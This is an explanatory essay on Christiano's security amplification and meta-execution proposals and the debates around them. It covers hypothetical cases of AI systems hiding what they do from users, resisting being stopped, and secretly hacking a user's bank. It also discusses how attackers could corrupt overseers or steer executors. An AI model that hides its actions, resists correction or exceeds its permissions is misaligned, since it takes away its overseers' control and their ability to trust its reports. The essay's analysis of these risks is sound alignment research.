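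The process can remove only the vulnerabilities that came from the person. Training may add new ones, such as strange behavior in response to a meaningless string that no overseer would react to. Suppose an attacker would need 1,024 days to break the amplified system, but every newly trained model has a flaw that takes twenty days to find. The attacker then needs only twenty days to break the model that people use, and another round of training may replace that flaw with a similar one.

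A model may also be unable to represent a secure policy. If safe behaviour depends on a distinction too complicated for the model to learn, better demonstrations will not help. Christiano's best case is therefore a policy as secure as the learning algorithm allows, and he leaves the weaknesses of learning as a separate problem.

Distillation also needs informed oversight: the overseer must understand enough about what the trained agent is doing to judge it. Security amplification cannot replace informed oversight, because its own training rounds depend on it. In a discussion with Christiano, another researcher pointed out that breaking a task into subtasks resembles programming, so executors can also introduce errors through the decomposition itself.

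### Why the idea fell out of discussion

Years after Christiano's proposal, Dai asked why people rarely talked about security amplification or meta-execution any more. He had searched the forum LessWrong and found one passing reference in the previous three years. He wondered whether researchers no longer thought the problem important, found it too hard, or had too many other problems and too few people to work on them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has also turned to other work. In a recent account of its research, ARC describes building mechanistic estimators for neural networks, one type of network at a time. This change doesn't show which of Dai's guesses is right.

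In the only reply to Dai's question, a commenter objected that these approaches sounded like "build a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents", and that such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

Defenders of amplification have answered similar objections elsewhere. One argued that human institutions go wrong mainly because their members compete for money and power, whereas copies of one agent would share a goal and could watch for signs that the group was going astray. Another pointed out that if every agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) agents, which could use strategies unavailable to any human office. But a group that large may also fail in ways that no human office has.

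In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano says that a group of corrigible agents need not itself be corrigible, meaning cooperative towards the user, honest and open to correction. One danger is that some patterns of behaviour spread through the group because they are good at spreading. For example, if executors give more of their budget to assistants who sound urgent, and later executors imitate whatever earned a larger budget, false urgency could become common without anyone intending it. Christiano thinks applying security and reliability amplification to groups could probably solve this, but says the tools to analyse it are missing.

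In Christiano's other example, two innocent questions cause the problem. An executor asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks what behaviour would be best according to those values. Suppose the description includes opening the chemical plant on time. If the user later tries to stop the project, resisting may be the best way to satisfy the stored description. The reply about competition does not address this case, because every executor has been helpful and worked towards the same goal. Christiano says the people in the system would have to understand which kinds of optimization cause such behaviour and avoid them, which requires theoretical progress as well as good sense.

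A critic on LessWrong suggested that an attacker might get a system that can run any computation to treat an input as a program and carry it out. The writer of a document could send executors from clause to clause in an order that produces whatever result the writer wants, without harming any of the executors. The critic compared this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker takes over a program by running fragments of its own code in a new order. William Saunders added that limiting what each executor sees could make such an attack harder to notice. This limit protects each executor but may therefore make the whole system less secure.

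In the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, one participant argues that developers can try to avoid the need for this kind of security by never creating powerful adversarial optimization. Christiano doubts that this is practical, because searching through many actions for the one with the highest predicted value works well, and he expects that a competitive system will have to do it. Iterated amplification also magnifies whatever optimization its human members do. A participant in that exchange replies that an overseer can at least adapt a search to the situation, for example by testing fewer candidates where a flaw in the scoring seems likely, whereas developers have to set the safeguards on an ordinary training process in advance.

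## The argument that small questions are safe questions

Christiano's three examples give some reason to hope that meta-execution makes particular attacks harder, but they don't cover weaknesses that nobody has thought of. He later sketched an argument that doesn't depend on the type of weakness. If dangerous messages are always fairly complex, a group can protect its members by making sure none of them ever has to read anything that complex.

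### From simple pieces to a safer group

Suppose some formula gives every question a complexity. A group of executors answers a complex question by repeatedly splitting it into less complex ones, until the pieces are too simple to divide. Let k₀ be the complexity at which splitting stops, and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on a single executor. If kᴬ is higher than k₀, the group can keep splitting a question until every piece is below kᴬ, and therefore safe. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on a single executor.

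For example, if complexity is measured in bits, a question one bit more complex takes twice as many random tries to find. Suppose an executor is safe with any question below 30 bits, and every round of amplification splits a question into pieces at least one bit simpler. A group of executors is then safe with any question below 31 bits, a group of such groups is safe below 32 bits, and after ten rounds the limit is 40 bits. Each round therefore doubles the difficulty of finding an unsafe question, as security amplification requires.

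Christiano says the argument needs five things:

- a procedure for breaking questions down
- a suitable definition of complexity
- an argument that every question more complex than k₀ breaks into strictly simpler pieces
- an argument that every question simpler than k₀ is safe
- an argument that the group is corrigible as long as every member is

Meta-execution is his candidate for the procedure. He considers the last item an open problem, and his example of executors who faithfully serve a stored description of the user's values shows how it could fail. For the other three, he offers a provisional definition, a short calculation and an estimate.

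### Complexity as rarity

Length is a poor measure of complexity, since a long question can be familiar and a short one bizarre. Christiano instead asks how likely a question is to come up when someone with no hostile intentions picks questions at random. This person first chooses at random among all the strategies for picking questions that are not "actively evil", and then follows the chosen strategy. One strategy might be to type a random string of characters, and another to ask about an event in the person's own life. If µ(Q) is the probability that the whole process produces question Q, the complexity of Q is

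k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million tries has about 20. "What does the user want?" is 24 characters long but might well come up that often, whereas a particular string of 24 random letters has a complexity of more than 110 bits.

In the most important strategy, which Christiano supposes the process uses half of the time, the person draws another question at random, begins to answer it, and returns one of the subquestions that arise. This defines µ partly in terms of itself, because drawing the other question may mean using the same strategy again. The process still ends, because it has an even chance of stopping at each level, and on average it goes down only one level.

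### When a subquestion is simpler than its parent

This strategy makes it possible to compare a subquestion with the questions it comes from. Suppose the subquestion Q′ can arise from several parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and each parent has N subquestions. The process uses the subquestion strategy with probability 1/2. It then draws the parent Q₁ with probability µ(Q₁), and picks Q′ from that parent's subquestions with probability 1/N. Multiplying these three numbers, and adding up the results for all the parents, gives

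µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The two sides need not be equal, because other strategies may also produce Q′. A subquestion is simpler than a given parent if it is more probable, and the formula guarantees this when that parent has less than 1/(2N) of the parents' total probability. Under this condition, someone who sees only the subquestion has little chance of guessing which parent it came from.

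If each parent has 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquestion must leave out slightly more than 5 bits of information about its parent. Suppose 64 parents, each with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, all lead to the same subquestion. Their probabilities total 2⁻³⁴, and dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so the subquestion has a complexity of at most 39 bits, one less than each parent. With 32 parents, the limit is 40 bits, and the formula does not guarantee a reduction. With a single parent, the limit is 45 bits, so the subquestion could be more complex than its parent.

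Pointers let a subquestion leave out much of its context. In Christiano's example, "when did [a] happen?" could come up when someone is working out whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. An executor who sees the subquestion knows neither what [a] is nor why anyone wants its date. If the subquestion instead began by quoting the chemical plant's entire safety argument, it would have only one plausible parent, and splitting the work this way would provide no protection as measured by the formula.

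Rare questions benefit most from sharing subquestions with common ones. Suppose 63 of the 64 parents have a complexity of 40 bits and the other has 30. The common parent supplies nearly all of the total probability, and the subquestion has a complexity of just under 35 bits at most. That is at least five bits less than each rare parent, but the formula doesn't guarantee a reduction for the common one. An attacker who hides something strange in a question would therefore gain little if executors answer it using the same subquestions they use for everyone else's questions.

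Splitting a question into more parts makes the condition stricter, because the process is less likely to pick any particular part. With 1,000 subquestions per parent, each has to leave out about 11 bits. The formula also can never show that a subquestion has a complexity below 5 bits when there are 16 subquestions per parent, because the parents' probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

Christiano gives two reasons why the situation should be better than the formula suggests. A simple subquestion may be common whatever its parent questions are. Also, the questions that reach an executor usually come from a partly random process, which makes the parent question harder to guess.

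To deal with this randomness, he extends the definition from a single question to a probability distribution η over questions. The complexity of η is the maximum of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all questions Q. Informally, it is the logarithm of the number of draws from µ needed to obtain one draw from η. If an executor chooses uniformly at random among 1,024 questions, each with a complexity of 40 bits, the distribution has a complexity of 30 bits, because any of the 1,024 will do.

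Taking the largest value lets a rare question determine the complexity of the whole distribution. Suppose an executor asks a 20-bit question 999 times in 1,000 and a 100-bit question the remaining time. The rare question gives the distribution a complexity of about 90 bits. Christiano therefore suggests that a smoothed version may be more useful. It is the lowest complexity of any distribution within a small total variation distance ε of η, where total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If ε is one in 1,000, smoothing removes the rare question and the complexity falls to 20 bits. But the executor can still ask the rare question, and a tree with a million such executors would produce it about a thousand times. So ε has to be very small for a large tree, unless reliability amplification can deal with the failures.

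Christiano writes of this definition that "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". He expects a better one to require that the links from subquestions to parent questions form a small set expander, a network in which any small group of points has most of its links to points outside the group. Without this property, a family of peculiar questions could arise almost entirely from one another, and executors could keep splitting them without reaching anything more ordinary. The formula describes what would make a subquestion simpler, but Christiano left the analysis open for others to take up, and nobody can yet conclude that meta-execution reliably produces such subquestions.

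### How small the pieces must be

The argument also needs an estimate of kᴬ, the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. This varies from person to person, so Christiano imagines a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has heard about every issue Christiano can think of. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack on such a person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He does not know where between these figures attacks would begin to appear.

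People could test the lower figure, 10⁸, directly. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano guesses that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by the ten is therefore equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random questions, and 10⁸ is well within that range. Christiano would be surprised if the search found an attack on a careful overseer.

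A search that finds no attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If one random question in 100 million is an attack, a sample of 100 million still has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take the equivalent of 300 million random questions. That is still practical, but testing the upper figure of 10³⁰ questions is not. Even if all eight billion people on Earth did the work, each a thousand times as efficiently as random sampling, it would take about 600 billion years.

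In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders treats each figure as the size of the set of inputs that an overseer may receive, and converts it into familiar units. The bits per unit in this table follow from his conversions.

| What the overseer may see | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 | 4 |
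| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 | 4.7 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 | 13.3 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 | about 2.6 |

The last row looks too generous. English prose is predictable, so a word in a sentence carries less information than a word picked at random. A common rough estimate is one bit per letter, or five to six bits per word, which makes the range about 5 to 18 words. By the same estimate, a 280-character social media post carries about 280 bits, far beyond the point at which Christiano feels unsafe. The texts best known for changing people's goals, such as political manifestos, are much longer. Their length suggests that very short messages are fairly safe, but it is weak evidence about strange strings of characters that nobody has had reason to write.

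The other rows can make the overseer seem more restricted than it has to be. A set of 10⁸ inputs could consist of common questions instead of every possible string of five letters. Because probabilities add up to at most 1, no more than 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of at least one in 10⁸, and these can include long ones. "Does [p] give a reason to believe [q]?" has eight words, counting the labels, but a system that evaluates arguments would ask it all the time. Christiano describes the restricted overseer as someone who can respond only to the billion most common questions, so this person can read whole sentences as long as they aren't new.

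### An overseer that fits in a table

Christiano's figures also show the size of the lookup table needed to replace a low-bandwidth overseer. At 30 seconds per input, recording responses to 10⁸ inputs would take about 500 person-years. At 100 characters per response, the table would take up about ten gigabytes. A billion inputs would take 5,000 person-years, which a large company could manage. A table for 10³⁰ inputs would be possible only in principle.

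The table can exactly replace the overseer only if the overseer does not remember earlier messages. A person who remembers ten messages responds to all ten together, so the table would need an entry for every possible sequence of messages. If the overseer varies the wording of subquestions at random, as the defence against dangerous phrases requires, the table also needs several responses for each input and a rule for choosing among them.

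Plain delegation relies on the hope that a sensible, well-meaning person takes every step. With a table as the overseer, safety depends instead on the people who fill it in. A research team might write down 100 million questions that its members believe cover all human reasoning, along with the subquestions to ask in each case and a short program for combining the replies. Or the team might write a manual and hire someone to follow it. That person could understand a misspelled question, whereas a table would need a separate entry for it. In both cases, most of the careful thinking has to happen before the system runs.

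Preparing in advance also has a large benefit. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai's 2018 reply to Christiano's argument, Saunders says the test is whether a community of AI researchers, with plenty of time, could train a person and a group of assistants to notice that a request is ambiguous, not whether that person would notice it alone in fifteen minutes. He thinks this might make it possible to guarantee, for a finite set of inputs, that the system never deliberately works towards bad outcomes, although he accepts that the attempt could fail.

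Dai objects that the people in such a system would be "human transistors" carrying out mechanical steps. He argues that if researchers know the steps well enough to train people in them, they could program a computer to follow them and do without an overseer. Christiano replies that a working algorithm might be far too slow to use, and that amplification and distillation could turn it into a fast one. He adds that even very small human judgements can express much more than hand-written rules. He considers speed the more important point, but it applies just as well when no human is involved, so he concedes much of Dai's objection. He is content with that outcome, and puts the chance that iterated amplification, if it works at all, will start from an explicit set of rules at about 50 per cent.

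Nobody knows how to write such a table. A participant in the discussion of *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggests asking a group of high-bandwidth overseers to design it, because they can read freely and use their common sense. An attack could corrupt the group, which could then hide the attack in its design and corrupt the people who check it. But the design might need only a moderately large group. For example, a tree of 10¹⁵ workers might be large enough to do the job and probably not meet an attack, even if a tree of 10²⁰ probably would. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how the risk grows with the size of a tree.

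### Replies are inputs too

Christiano's formula compares questions with subquestions, but executors also read the replies. "What does this paragraph mean?" is a very common question, and the reply could contain almost anything. For this reason, Saunders counts replies as part of the overseer's input. An executor who receives a 20-bit question and four unrelated 20-bit replies has taken in about 100 bits, the level at which Christiano feels unsafe, even though each message was simple.

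Pointers can keep replies short. If the reply is "The meaning is [m]", the executor learns almost nothing until it looks at [m]. Another option is to allow only "yes" or "no" replies. An executor with a 20-bit question could receive six of these and stay within the limit of 10⁸ possible inputs.

Short replies also make it harder for one corrupted executor to corrupt others. If it can answer only "yes" or "no", it can lie to its parent but has no room for a persuasive argument. With slightly longer replies, it could spread the argument over several messages. The first reply would only have to prompt the parent to ask a particular follow-up question, and each later reply could move the parent a little closer to being corrupted. Christiano defines an attack in a conversation as a sequence of messages, which includes this case, but a safety test that examined messages one at a time would miss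 it.

### A benign process is a poor model of an attacker

The definition of µ leaves out hostile strategies, so it can greatly overstate how hard attacks are for a hostile person to find. A threat aimed at one overseer's particular fears might come up once in 10²⁵ well-meant questions, but somebody who knows that overseer could write it in an afternoon. Christiano allows at most a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits, for deliberate search. A program that tested a billion candidates a second on an accurate model of the overseer would try about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year, equivalent to 55 bits, even if it chose them blindly.

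If executors see only messages from a list that people have checked in full, even a clever attacker cannot send them an untested one, so developers need not rely on the attacker's bad luck. Testing a random sample does not give this assurance. If there are 100 million permitted questions, all equally likely to be drawn, a sample of 100 million draws would miss about 37 million of them, and an attacker needs only one of those. It would take about 1.8 billion draws to bring the expected number of missed questions down to one. Going through the list in order is much quicker, but is possible only near the lower end of Christiano's range.

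### Harm that no single piece contains

Even a perfectly checked list protects only the individual executors. Suppose the chemical plant has three gas alarms, and a maintenance plan requires switching off each of them for a day. One executor is asked "Is it safe to switch off [a] for a day if [b] and [c] stay on?" and correctly answers yes. Two others correctly answer yes to the same question about the other alarms. If all three alarms go off on the same day, the plant has no protection, although every question was simple, every reply was true and nobody was corrupted. Someone has to ask whether the dates overlap, and simplifying the questions does not make it more likely that anyone will.

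An attacker could look for such combinations on purpose, as the critic who compared meta-execution to return-oriented programming feared. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of software that can unexpectedly run any computation, gives reason to take this possibility seriously. Meta-execution can run any computation by design, and according to the catalogue's introduction, almost any sufficiently complex system may turn out to have this ability unless its designers have carefully prevented it.

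That does not settle whether a particular system is open to attack. A system that can run any program does not necessarily let outsiders choose the program, and its security depends on which states an attacker can bring about by supplying inputs. If the executors decide what to ask and treat the document only as material to ask about, its writer may have little influence over the order of the steps. The writer has much more influence if the executors follow the document's structure clause by clause. Christiano's measure assigns a question the same complexity in both cases, because it depends on how often the question comes up and not on who caused someone to ask it.

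## What is lost when nobody sees the whole task

Giving executors only small questions may protect them from attacks, but it can also stop them from using what they know, because people can do many things only when they see the whole task. Wei Dai gave Christiano the example of translation, and much of the later argument about meta-execution starts from it.

### A translator who may not read the sentence

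Suppose someone has learned to translate French into English by studying many paired phrases. They may be able to translate only by reading the French and noticing what English comes to mind. If so, they can't explain how they do it, so they can't split the work of translating a phrase between two assistants.

Some of a translator's work can be divided. In "L'avocat n'est pas mûr", "avocat" could mean lawyer or avocado. One executor can report both meanings, another can report that "mûr" means ripe or mature, and a third can judge which combination is more likely. But a translator has to read the whole sentence to judge that one English version sounds natural and another stiff, and often can't explain that judgement.

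Christiano proposed to keep dividing tasks and accept the loss in quality. A translation, for example, will be worse if no translator looks at the whole sentence. After enough rounds of amplification, the agent may know no French at all and be able to do little more than suggest using a dictionary.

Dai asked how such a system could match the best machine translators of 2018, neural networks trained on pairs of sentences, even if the overseer was an expert who translated better than those networks did. The only way he could see was for each executor to do the arithmetic of a single artificial neuron, ignoring everything they knew about the two languages. Christiano thought a more natural method would probably work. Executors would first turn the French text into a representation of its meaning, by trying every way of splitting the text, and then express that meaning in English.

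Dai proposed a test sentence with an ambiguity that is easy to miss. It said that "some of the undisciplined children in his class" were unable to keep still for more than a few seconds, which might mean that a few of the undisciplined children were this restless or that the undisciplined children generally were. Christiano's sketch of a decomposition produced only one reading. He doubted that executors would find the other without searching a very large database for similar phrases, or going through nearby meanings that a writer might have confused with the obvious one. The example shows how much extra work a tree may need to notice something that one attentive reader could see at once. It doesn't cleanly compare divided and undivided work, though, because Christiano had read the whole sentence himself and still acknowledged that he might have missed a reading.

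Dai also pointed out that learning the steps that lead to an ability can be harder than learning the ability directly. A system that translates in parts needs explicit knowledge of grammar and idiom. Machine learning could already produce good translators, but Dai knew of no model that had learned to apply linguistics well enough to reproduce that skill. A scheme that could eventually reach any ability might therefore still fall behind ordinary training. Christiano agreed that this restriction applies to iterated amplification in general. He said the problem would be mostly trivial without it, because the executors could do all the research needed to build a safe AI and then hand over to that AI.

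A delegation tree also has difficulty learning from mistakes. When a neural network mistranslates a sentence, training works backwards from the error and adjusts each part of the network according to how much that part contributed. The human judgement in a delegation tree stays fixed, so Saunders suggested keeping background knowledge in messages that executors can replace with corrected versions. The executors would start from the correct translation, work out at each point in the tree how the replies below would have to change, and follow those changes down. One pass would take about as much work as running the tree once.

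Dai doubted that the executors could locate the fault. If the tree has one large branch for each possible meaning of a sentence, learning that the tree's answer used the wrong meaning doesn't identify which of the thousands of replies in those branches was mistaken. A programmer debugging translation software can look at an intermediate result and see that it makes no sense, but that takes a feel for language, which the executors have lost. Saunders replied that people who train neural networks face a similar problem, and that they adjust everything a little and try again. That works for numbers, which a program can change by tiny amounts, but it is less clear what a tiny change to a grammatical rule would be.

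### A weaker overseer that might still be universal

Christiano calls the person left after these losses an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. His scheme depends on whether this overseer is universal, meaning that enough copies, combined through repeated meta-execution, can form groups of any level of intelligence. Otherwise the groups get stuck at some level, however many copies join them.

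A universal group can still fail at tasks that one person can do, because it may lack the knowledge. A computer processor's basic instructions contain no French, but it can run a translation program. Similarly, a group that knows no French might work out how to learn it from books, recordings and human translators, and store the results in the agent's memory. Christiano thinks this memory could hold as much as an ordinary trained agent might have learned. The group would still face the security problem of weighing each outside source's benefit against the risk of reading it, but Christiano hopes this becomes separate from the problem of training the agent.

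If the impoverished overseer is universal, its permitted questions form a small core of reasoning. A lookup table of responses to them, used enough times, could then produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Some such core must exist if humans are universal, since it could consist of every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. But that set is far too large to be useful. A person who asked a question every 30 seconds, 16 hours a day for 80 years, would ask about 56 million, and the core would also have to contain every question they could have asked instead. Christiano says that finding a small core seems to require a better understanding of intelligence.

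He thought this was where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the mathematical foundations of reasoning, was most likely to add something valuable. He expected the core to automate metaphilosophy, which is his and Dai's term for the way people arrive at answers to questions such as which theory of rational decision is correct. He didn't expect it to contain the answers themselves. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists metaphilosophy among the problems researchers would have to solve before they could use a low-bandwidth overseer at all. A high-bandwidth overseer could read a summary of a difficult decision and might choose well enough without an explicit theory.

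The same concern probably explains why Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that meta-execution "on its own can't work". The note doesn't include a reason, but in 2016 he had said that the greatest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all, and by 2018 he had accepted Dai's translation example and added learning from outside sources to the plan. Meta-execution by itself can only combine what executors can contribute in small pieces, so any necessary skill that can't be divided that way has to come from another source.

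### A picture reduced to single pixels

Recognising what a picture shows looks like another skill that people can't divide, because hardly anyone can say how they know that an animal is a cat. Christiano tested this with a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who was studying debate between AI systems as a method of oversight. Two debaters make competing claims about an image that the judge can't see. One might say that it shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears. If the other disputes this, the first might say that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue with simpler and simpler claims until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at.

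After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Each disputed claim rests on simpler claims, so the game produces a tree of claims from "this is a cat" down to the colour of individual pixels. He concluded that amplification could work up the same tree to classify the image, even though no executor would see more than a tiny part of it.

This is good evidence that someone can check a judgement in small pieces after making it as a whole, but weaker evidence that executors can reach the judgement themselves. The debaters had seen the image, so they knew that the ears were worth mentioning and where to find them. Executors without that view would have to search. Suppose an image has about a million pixels and each claim covers half as much of it as the claim above. A debate follows only one path of 20 steps, because the debaters choose which half to dispute.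 A tree with no debaters may have to examine all million pixels and try many descriptions of each region. Similarly, executors might be able to confirm a good translation that a fluent speaker had produced and defended, but be unable to produce it themselves.

### Knowing what somebody means

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai extended the translation example to dividing tasks, the skill the whole scheme depends on. Dividing a task well requires understanding what the user means, being competent enough to choose useful subtasks, and being corrigible. People may store all three kinds of knowledge the way they store their knowledge of French, in a form they can use only on a whole request in its context.

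Dai described what he does when he tries to be corrigible. He forms a picture of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for an action that satisfies the request and respects the user's values, but above all leaves the user in control. Each step depends on information, habits and judgement that he couldn't fully put into words. He argued that an overseer trained only on small pieces would take requests too literally without realising it, because noticing that a sentence is ambiguous requires a good grasp of the language.

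Another critic of factored cognition, Ought's term for reasoning in small separate tasks, describes the mind as millions of small routines, each triggered by its own cue. An engineer reading a maintenance plan may feel uneasy about one date before remembering, without being prompted, that half the staff will be on holiday. In a delegation tree, that knowledge is used only if an executor asks for it.

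Dai considered whether learning from outside sources could solve the problem, as Christiano had proposed for French. An amplified system could study texts and recordings, and ask people what it means to be helpful. Dai objected that if the executors supply little except literal-minded obedience, it is unclear why this is better than training an ordinary model on the same sources. He also argued that the original dilemma returns when the system questions an outside person. Large, rich questions might corrupt that person and so teach the system a corrupted idea of helpfulness, while small questions would leave out the knowledge it needs. Dai concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, at least in any way clear to him.

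### What Dai and Christiano conceded

Much of the discussion concerned an example from Dai, in which a user asks an AI to make some money and it secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know that the user thinks this is wrong. Dai thought that splitting a task into small pieces makes this kind of failure likely. Christiano called it a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it kept the hack secret because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways of getting correction. He considered those failures easier to avoid than every possible misunderstanding because they require the AI to do something specific to escape control. Saunders drew the line between incompetence and incorrigibility differently. He thought the AI should have known that pursuing a rough model of someone's morals too hard leads to bad results,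 even if it knew little about that person.

Christiano hoped that corrigibility would create a "basin of attraction", meaning that an AI which made mistakes but accepted correction would tend to move towards what its users wanted. The AI would need enough competence to be inside the basin, but he expected this to require much less than a complete understanding of the user. He agreed with Dai that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He was looking for a core that would stay corrigible and get better at modelling users as amplification made it larger.

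Dai accepted that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigibility", and added a warning to the top of his post. He no longer had a strong intuition about whether a core could be corrigible if corrigibility didn't include modelling a user as well as a typical person can. Christiano accepted part of the blame because his description of corrigibility had been unclear. He called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his own best guess about how amplification could work.

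They agreed less about Dai's "human transistors". Christiano had mainly replied that amplification could make a correct but very slow algorithm fast. Dai asked why nobody would instead use an approximation method designed for that algorithm, as computer scientists often do. Christiano replied that the result would have to compete with AI systems trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, so the method has to draw on the same source of power. He knew of no other proposal that did, but said one would be a fine replacement. His case for amplification therefore depended on the lack of another method that could make a slow, safe algorithm fast enough to be useful, and no longer on human executors.

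Dai also worried about the period before a system becomes very capable. People have inherited and learned a great deal about what other people value, whereas a system built from small pieces would have to improvise. It could do worse than a human at first, and it could also fail later if its improvised methods never improved. Christiano answered that the same could happen with thousands of other abilities, such as negotiating treaties or anticipating problems five years ahead. Dai thought that understanding values and doing philosophy were special because a system needs them to find substitutes for the other abilities. Christiano acknowledged that dangerous misunderstandings might be more common in a world that used his approach, and that moral progress might lag behind other progress. He aimed for an AI that could discuss these risks sensibly with people and act with reasonable caution,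 given its limits.

### Corrigible executors in an incorrigible group

A group of executors may not be corrigible even if each one knows enough to be. Saunders explained how Christiano's two innocent-looking questions, what the user wants and what behaviour is best according to that answer, can go wrong. Call the system's description of the user's values *V\**. If the system tells the user that it is maximising *V\**, the user may correct it, and the corrected behaviour will score worse on *V\**. A system that searches hard enough for the best behaviour according to *V\** will therefore find reasons to hide what it is doing.

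Saunders asked whether the procedure would be safe if the description was at least as good as the model of the user that the system applied in the second step, or if the system optimised only mildly. Christiano said it would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good description, because the second step used the wrong question. He suggested asking instead, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is [V], what should I do?"

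Suppose the system thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the user wants the chemical plant to open today, and a 10 per cent chance that the user would want to wait. Opening gains 10 points in the first case and loses 50 in the second. Waiting scores zero, and asking the user first loses one point.

| | Value of opening without asking | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| The system treats its best guess as the user's values | 10 | 9 |
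| The system treats its best guess as a guess | 4 | 8 |

In the first row, asking the user a question can only waste a point. In the second, the answer might prevent a serious mistake, so asking is worth twice as much as going ahead. Economists call this benefit the value of information.

Dai had assumed that the original description of the user's values would already include uncertainty. Christiano replied that the system must also represent that the description is supposed to match this particular user's values. Otherwise it has no reason to treat the user's objections as evidence about those values. Saunders had also found the original example confusing, and Dai guessed that more than 80 per cent of readers would. This should worry anyone writing instructions for executors, because both men had followed the proposal closely, while each executor may see only a sentence or two.

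The rewording also has to carry through to the smallest tasks. Christiano said an executor should never ask "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" It should ask for the fastest way to do so corrigibly, or ask for a method together with its advantages and drawbacks. When executors plan backwards from a goal, they should notice if a step is meant to keep the user from stopping them. He expected this care to require a larger tree for the same performance. He thought it looked feasible but wasn't sure executors could keep it up throughout, and he said he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

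A group can also go wrong without anyone asking a dangerous question, if a harmful pattern spreads from one executor to the next. One LessWrong writer calls such patterns in HCH attractors, meaning sets of messages where a person who reads one tends to write another from the same set. For example, very sad text might reliably lead people to write more of it. Attractors need not be harmful, since careful reasoning might also encourage more careful reasoning.

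Whether a pattern spreads depends on how often people pass it on. If each executor who reads it sends three messages and repeats the pattern in 40 per cent of them, each case leads on average to 1.2 more, and after 50 steps one case has become about 9,000. If executors repeat it in only 30 per cent, each case leads on average to 0.9 more, and the pattern will probably die out. A small change in people's habits can remove an attractor. Ordinary human tendencies can create one without an outside attacker, so searching the system's inputs for attacks might not reveal it. Short messages leave less room for a pattern, but they also make it less likely that any executor will see enough of the group to notice one.

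### Yudkowsky's bureaucracy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a more general objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He had asked Christiano what a large group of small agents would look like before training compressed it into one model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass along one another's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese.

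Searle used the person's ignorance to argue that the room doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion and argues that the room may understand Chinese, but then the person inside has no influence over what it says and couldn't use it to order the food they like. Similarly, executors can apply their good intentions only to things they understand. If the group understands something that none of its members do, their honesty and goodwill may have no effect on how it uses that knowledge.

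Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. A network's Hessian is a table that describes how the slope of its error changes as its parameters change. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the method uses the Hessian without ever writing it out. Yudkowsky chose this method because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. He imagined agents who know only arithmetic, live for one day, and are clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent such a method, unless they were blindly operating a machine that ran somebody else's intelligent program. If they did invent it by following steps they didn't understand, they couldn't tell whether the group was using it for good or harm.

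Christiano agreed that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning, and his argument had never relied on the assumption that it would be. He argued that a system becomes misaligned because of particular optimization pressures inside it. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing them, and repeat. To keep the group safe, executors would need to recognise dangerous kinds of search and refuse to start them, but they would not need to understand Hessian-free optimization.

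This changes what the executors have to understand and may greatly reduce it, but the example of the two innocent questions shows that they can still start a dangerous search by accident. Christiano accepted that a group that does so is no safer than any other unaligned system. He thought he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how far people can divide intellectual work, and proposed settling this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. They could not try Yudkowsky's own example because machine learning in 2018 was nowhere near inventing new algorithms.

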